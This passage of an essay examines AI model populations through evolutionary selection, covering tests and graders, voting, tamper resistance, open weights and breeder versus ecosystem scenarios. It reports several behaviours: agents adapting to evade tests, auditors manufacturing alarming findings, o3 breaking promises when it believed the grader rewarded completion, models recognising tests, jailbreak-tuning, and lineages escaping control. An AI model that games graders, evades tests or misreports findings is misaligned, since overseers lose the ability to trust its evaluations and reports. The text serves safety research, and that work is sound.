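A second test could prevent this if evading the first test did not help agents evade the second. It would need to catch only 10% of the evasive agents, because the two tests together would then remove 14.5%. Agents that evade both could still appear later. The developer should therefore also keep some tests purely for measurement, because agents have less opportunity to adapt to tests that are never used to decide which agents survive.

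Many developers now use AI auditors to test their models. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, cite a benchmark on which production auditing systems largely failed against models hardened against them. They trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to find hidden behaviours planted in other models' system prompts, and it eventually matched the larger Claude Opus 4.6. But auditors are also shaped by selection, through whoever grades their reports. Under the first two reward schemes, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to report conclusions it had not established.

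### Training as selection by graders

Selection also happens while a developer trains a single model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Behaviours that score well become more common at the expense of others, much as successful types do in a population.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this analogy to predict which behaviours will spread. For a common training method called GRPO, it gives the change in a behaviour's log-weight per batch as

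Δθ = κη · π · Ā,

where π is the share of answers that show the behaviour, Ā is their average advantage in score over the group, and κη is a constant of the training recipe. Advantages within a group average to zero. If the behaviour scores g standard deviations above the alternatives, Ā is therefore (1 − π)g, and the change is proportional to π(1 − π)g. For a fixed g, a behaviour that appears in 1% of answers gains weight about 25 times more slowly than one that appears in half of them.

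During reinforcement learning, a rare behaviour that the grader favours can stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly. The report predicts gains from how common a behaviour is before this stage and how strongly the reward favours it, then compares these predictions with actual gains across 318 training runs. Testing a model only before reinforcement learning would miss the changes that selection causes later.

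Selecting models by their grader scores can also favour models that aim for whatever the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Ordinary tests cannot distinguish such a model from one that follows its developer's intentions, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended.

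Højmark and colleagues separated what the grader rewards from what OpenAI's leadership prefers by changing the models' beliefs about both. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing the task. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The models came from early and late in one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training.

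| Stage of training | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

After training, the model's honesty depended much more on what it believed about the grader. The right-hand column alone doesn't show this, because there the model just appears more honest. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

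The result may not generalize. The trend in o3 varied from task to task, and the documents seem to have made honesty more salient regardless of which party they described as preferring it. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces "Trait Selection Decomposition", a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which may help explain why models differ. These measurements could show whether a trait spreads because the reward favours it directly or for some other reason, and the remedies would differ. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader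 rewards helps on every task, unlike a habit that suits only one.

The second test proposed above catches agents that have adapted to one particular test, but a model that recognises tests in general could pass both. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models, including GPT-5.5, that treated a choice between the user and the grader as a test and answered accordingly.

### Comparing agents with a stored model

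To find out whether a fine-tuned fork has kept the original model's values, a developer has to put both models in the same situations and compare what they do. A checksum isn't enough, because it shows only whether the models differ, and every fine-tuned fork differs from its original.

Each fork should be compared with the original, not with its immediate parent. Suppose a check tolerates a rise of two percentage points in harmful responses. If each fork is compared only with its parent, the rate can rise by 40 points in 20 generations without any fork failing. Comparing every fork with the stored original limits the total rise among forks that pass to two points.

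Finding rare behaviour through testing takes many trials. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, a developer needs about 300 trials if it occurs in one in 100 situations and about 30,000 if it occurs in one in 10,000. The test situations must also resemble the agent's real work, with the same instructions, memory and tools.

An old model's behaviour is also a poor baseline for evaluating new abilities. If a fork can manage a company's accounts and the original could not, we can learn little from the original's behaviour about what honest accounting by the fork would look like. Højmark and colleagues' method partly avoids this problem because it compares two copies of the current model that differ only in what they believe about the grader.

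### Majority voting

Voting limits the harm that a changed agent can do while it remains in the population. Suppose three agents each make the wrong decision 5% of the time and act only on a majority. At least two are wrong with probability

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725,

or about 0.7%, if their errors are independent.

Errors by copies of the same model are correlated, because exact copies share every mistaken belief and value and behave differently only because of chance and context. For example, copies might succeed or fail together in half of all decisions and err independently in the other half.

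| Voters | Wrong decisions, independent errors | Wrong decisions, half shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 2.5% |

Adding more voters soon stops helping. Using different base models would make their errors less similar, but models trained on much of the same text will still share some errors.

A vote also strengthens whichever type is in the majority. If 11% of agents have changed, as in the testing example with d = 0.5, a random panel of three has a changed majority 3.4% of the time. If 60% have changed, the panel has a changed majority 65% of the time, which is worse than asking a single agent. If AFlow's workflow had taken a majority vote among three independent attempts, refusals would still have fallen, from 36% to 30%, because they were in the minority.

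Voting also does not stop changed agents from multiplying. While these agents are few, they lose votes and the group's decisions look sound, so their share can grow unnoticed until they start to win. Developers can avoid this by recording which agents lose votes and examining them more closely.

### Training that resists later changes

Some developers try to make a model resistant to tampering before anyone modifies it. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the resistance of 21 open models, five of them versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with special defences. They used nine kinds of tampering, from harmless fine-tuning to direct manipulation of the model's internal activity. For each model and method, they tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful one that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by no more than 10%.

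All 21 models failed, each with a worst result above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how fully a model complies with harmful requests. The most damaging method was usually jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model on harmful examples combined with the kinds of tricks people use to get round refusals. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review of earlier defences, whose inventors had often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training. When other researchers attacked these defences, the best withstood only several hundred steps.

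These are worst cases, and most customers are not attackers. The modification rate in a market depends more on how a model responds to fine-tuning that isn't designed to remove its values. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI report more encouraging results for that kind of change in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations that rewarded 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 independent tests of alignment and related behaviour.

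They then fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice and measured how far their scores fell, on scales from 0 to 1:

| Test | Fall without trait training | Fall with trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

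The trained model still learned to give bad medical advice, but this affected its other behaviour much less. Trait training therefore seems to have reduced the harm from a change more than the chance of one. However, a narrow change is harder to detect, because it shows up only in tests that cover the affected subject.

Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the model without trait training had not gone through this stage of reinforcement learning, so a long run of ordinary reinforcement learning might have produced some of the same resistance. A fairer comparison, of resistance to prompts, used a model with equally long ordinary training. When a system prompt told the models to give poor medical guidance, the trait-trained model's average score fell by 0.12, while the ordinarily trained model's fell by 0.25.

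In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the core results, including the resistance to harmful prompts, on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, but found much weaker effects in other models. They suspect that their synthetic training data was not good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve.

### Why released weights escape removal

A company that runs its model on its own servers can screen customers' fine-tuning data, test the resulting forks and shut down the bad ones. Once it has published the weights, it can do none of this. Hossain and colleagues point out that people redistribute and adapt open models without oversight, so providers cannot enforce any defence during or after fine-tuning. Any protection must already be in the weights. A website can delete a harmful fork, but downloaded copies keep working.

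In the testing model, released weights have d = 0. The original then lasts only if changed forks multiply more slowly than unchanged ones by more than μ (5% in the example). This condition may hold for values that users notice and want, such as honesty about whether a program works. It is unlikely to hold for refusals, which mainly protect people other than the user.

Testing the company's own forks more strictly does not make up for this, because the company's d applies only on its own servers and customers who dislike the tests can switch to an open model. Those customers would give up little, since Hossain and colleagues put the best open models only several months behind the best closed ones.

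### Breeders and ecosystems

In an April 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two ways AI could evolve. In "breeder" scenarios, people decide which traits count as fit and control reproduction, as farmers do with cattle. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Müller and colleagues argue that selfish replication then reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, and that decades of experiments with digital organisms show this even in very simple systems. Such behavior does not require high intelligence, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects.

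They propose gating replication, treating variants of models as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that they no longer favour deception or escape from control. They also want human control over reproduction to be centralised and complete, because even a rare escape can spread. If one agent in 100,000 escapes control and its lineage grows 10% faster per generation than the rest, its descendants will equal all the others in number after about 121 generations. Checking agents individually may also not be enough, since Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, proves that a population can breach a safety limit even when every agent passes its own check.

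The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich had already argued in 2025 that AI evolution is closer to domestication than to natural selection. They hold that the more foresight and intelligence direct an evolutionary process, the less it resembles natural selection. Because people can select AI systems for docility and obedience, they argue, even a ruthless market need not favour selfish ones. They accept that AI systems that "went feral", reproducing without human supervision, could be gravely dangerous. Boudry replied to the PNAS paper in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). He welcomes the paper's distinction between breeding and ecosystems, which he sees as close to his own, but thinks the feral scenario is further off than Müller and colleagues suggest.

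They also disagree about breeding. Animal breeders selected for traits such as milk yield, which don't help a cow escape human control. AI developers select for intelligence, which Müller and colleagues expect to make systems better at deceiving people and evading control.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich. It argues that AI systems selected for usefulness tend to become submissive and sycophantic, the opposite of selfish, and that the greater danger is that they confirm users in unrealistic beliefs. This offers some reassurance about AI seizing power, but it also concedes that domestication can erode values, since an agent that learns to tell customers what they want to hear has lost its honesty. Breeders can select only for what they observe, which is why deception spreads in Harris's model.

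Present AI populations also don't fit neatly into either scenario. People choose nearly every fork on a public repository, so this is breeding, but there are thousands of breeders with different aims and nobody controls the whole population. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) adds that AI systems might find useful code elsewhere and incorporate it. Controlling one company's lineages would not prevent this.

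### The cost of fixing values

A method that protects good values from change also protects mistaken ones. Suppose the reference model has a faulty value, and a customer makes a fork that corrects it. A test that compares forks with the reference model will flag the correction as a defect. With a = 0.1 and d = 0.5, the corrected lineage shrinks by 45% per generation even though customers prefer it. The correction can spread only if someone recognises the mistake and changes the reference model.

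Whether it is better to freeze a model's values or allow revision depends on how often revision corrects mistaken values and how often it spoils sound ones. Suppose that 20% of a model's values are mistaken, and that each round of revision corrects 30% of the mistaken values and spoils 2% of the sound ones. In the long run, 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.30), or about 6%, of the values are mistaken, so revision is much better than freezing. If each round spoils 10% of the sound values, the long-run figure is 25%, and freezing is better. The two are equal when each round spoils 7.5% of the sound values.

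Commercial fine-tuning is likely to fall on the wrong side of that line, because nobody doing it is trying to correct values and its known side effects are mostly harmful. A deliberate review, with tests before and after, is more likely to fall on the right side. This favours strictly limiting incidental changes while keeping a way to make intended ones. Perfect preservation, as Finnveden and colleagues describe it, would prevent both kinds of change.

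A developer who trains each model on its predecessor's output could pass on a mistaken value even while trying to remove it, because traits can pass from one model to the next through filtered data. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* cites experiments in which traits were passed on this way even though the models filtering the data had information about what to look for.

Jagadeesh and colleagues offer some evidence that resistance to bad changes need not prevent good ones. A prompt that encouraged careful medical guidance raised the scores of the trait-trained model and the comparison model by about the same amount, 0.09. But the training had already rewarded this behaviour. A harder test is whether a later developer can train away a trait that turns out to be a mistake.

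One response is to train models to accept correction, one of the 15 traits. Recent models are still relatively weak at this, and it conflicts with tamper resistance unless the model can tell who is entitled to correct it. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights whether it removes a mistake or a safeguard, and the model has no reliable sign of who made the change or why.
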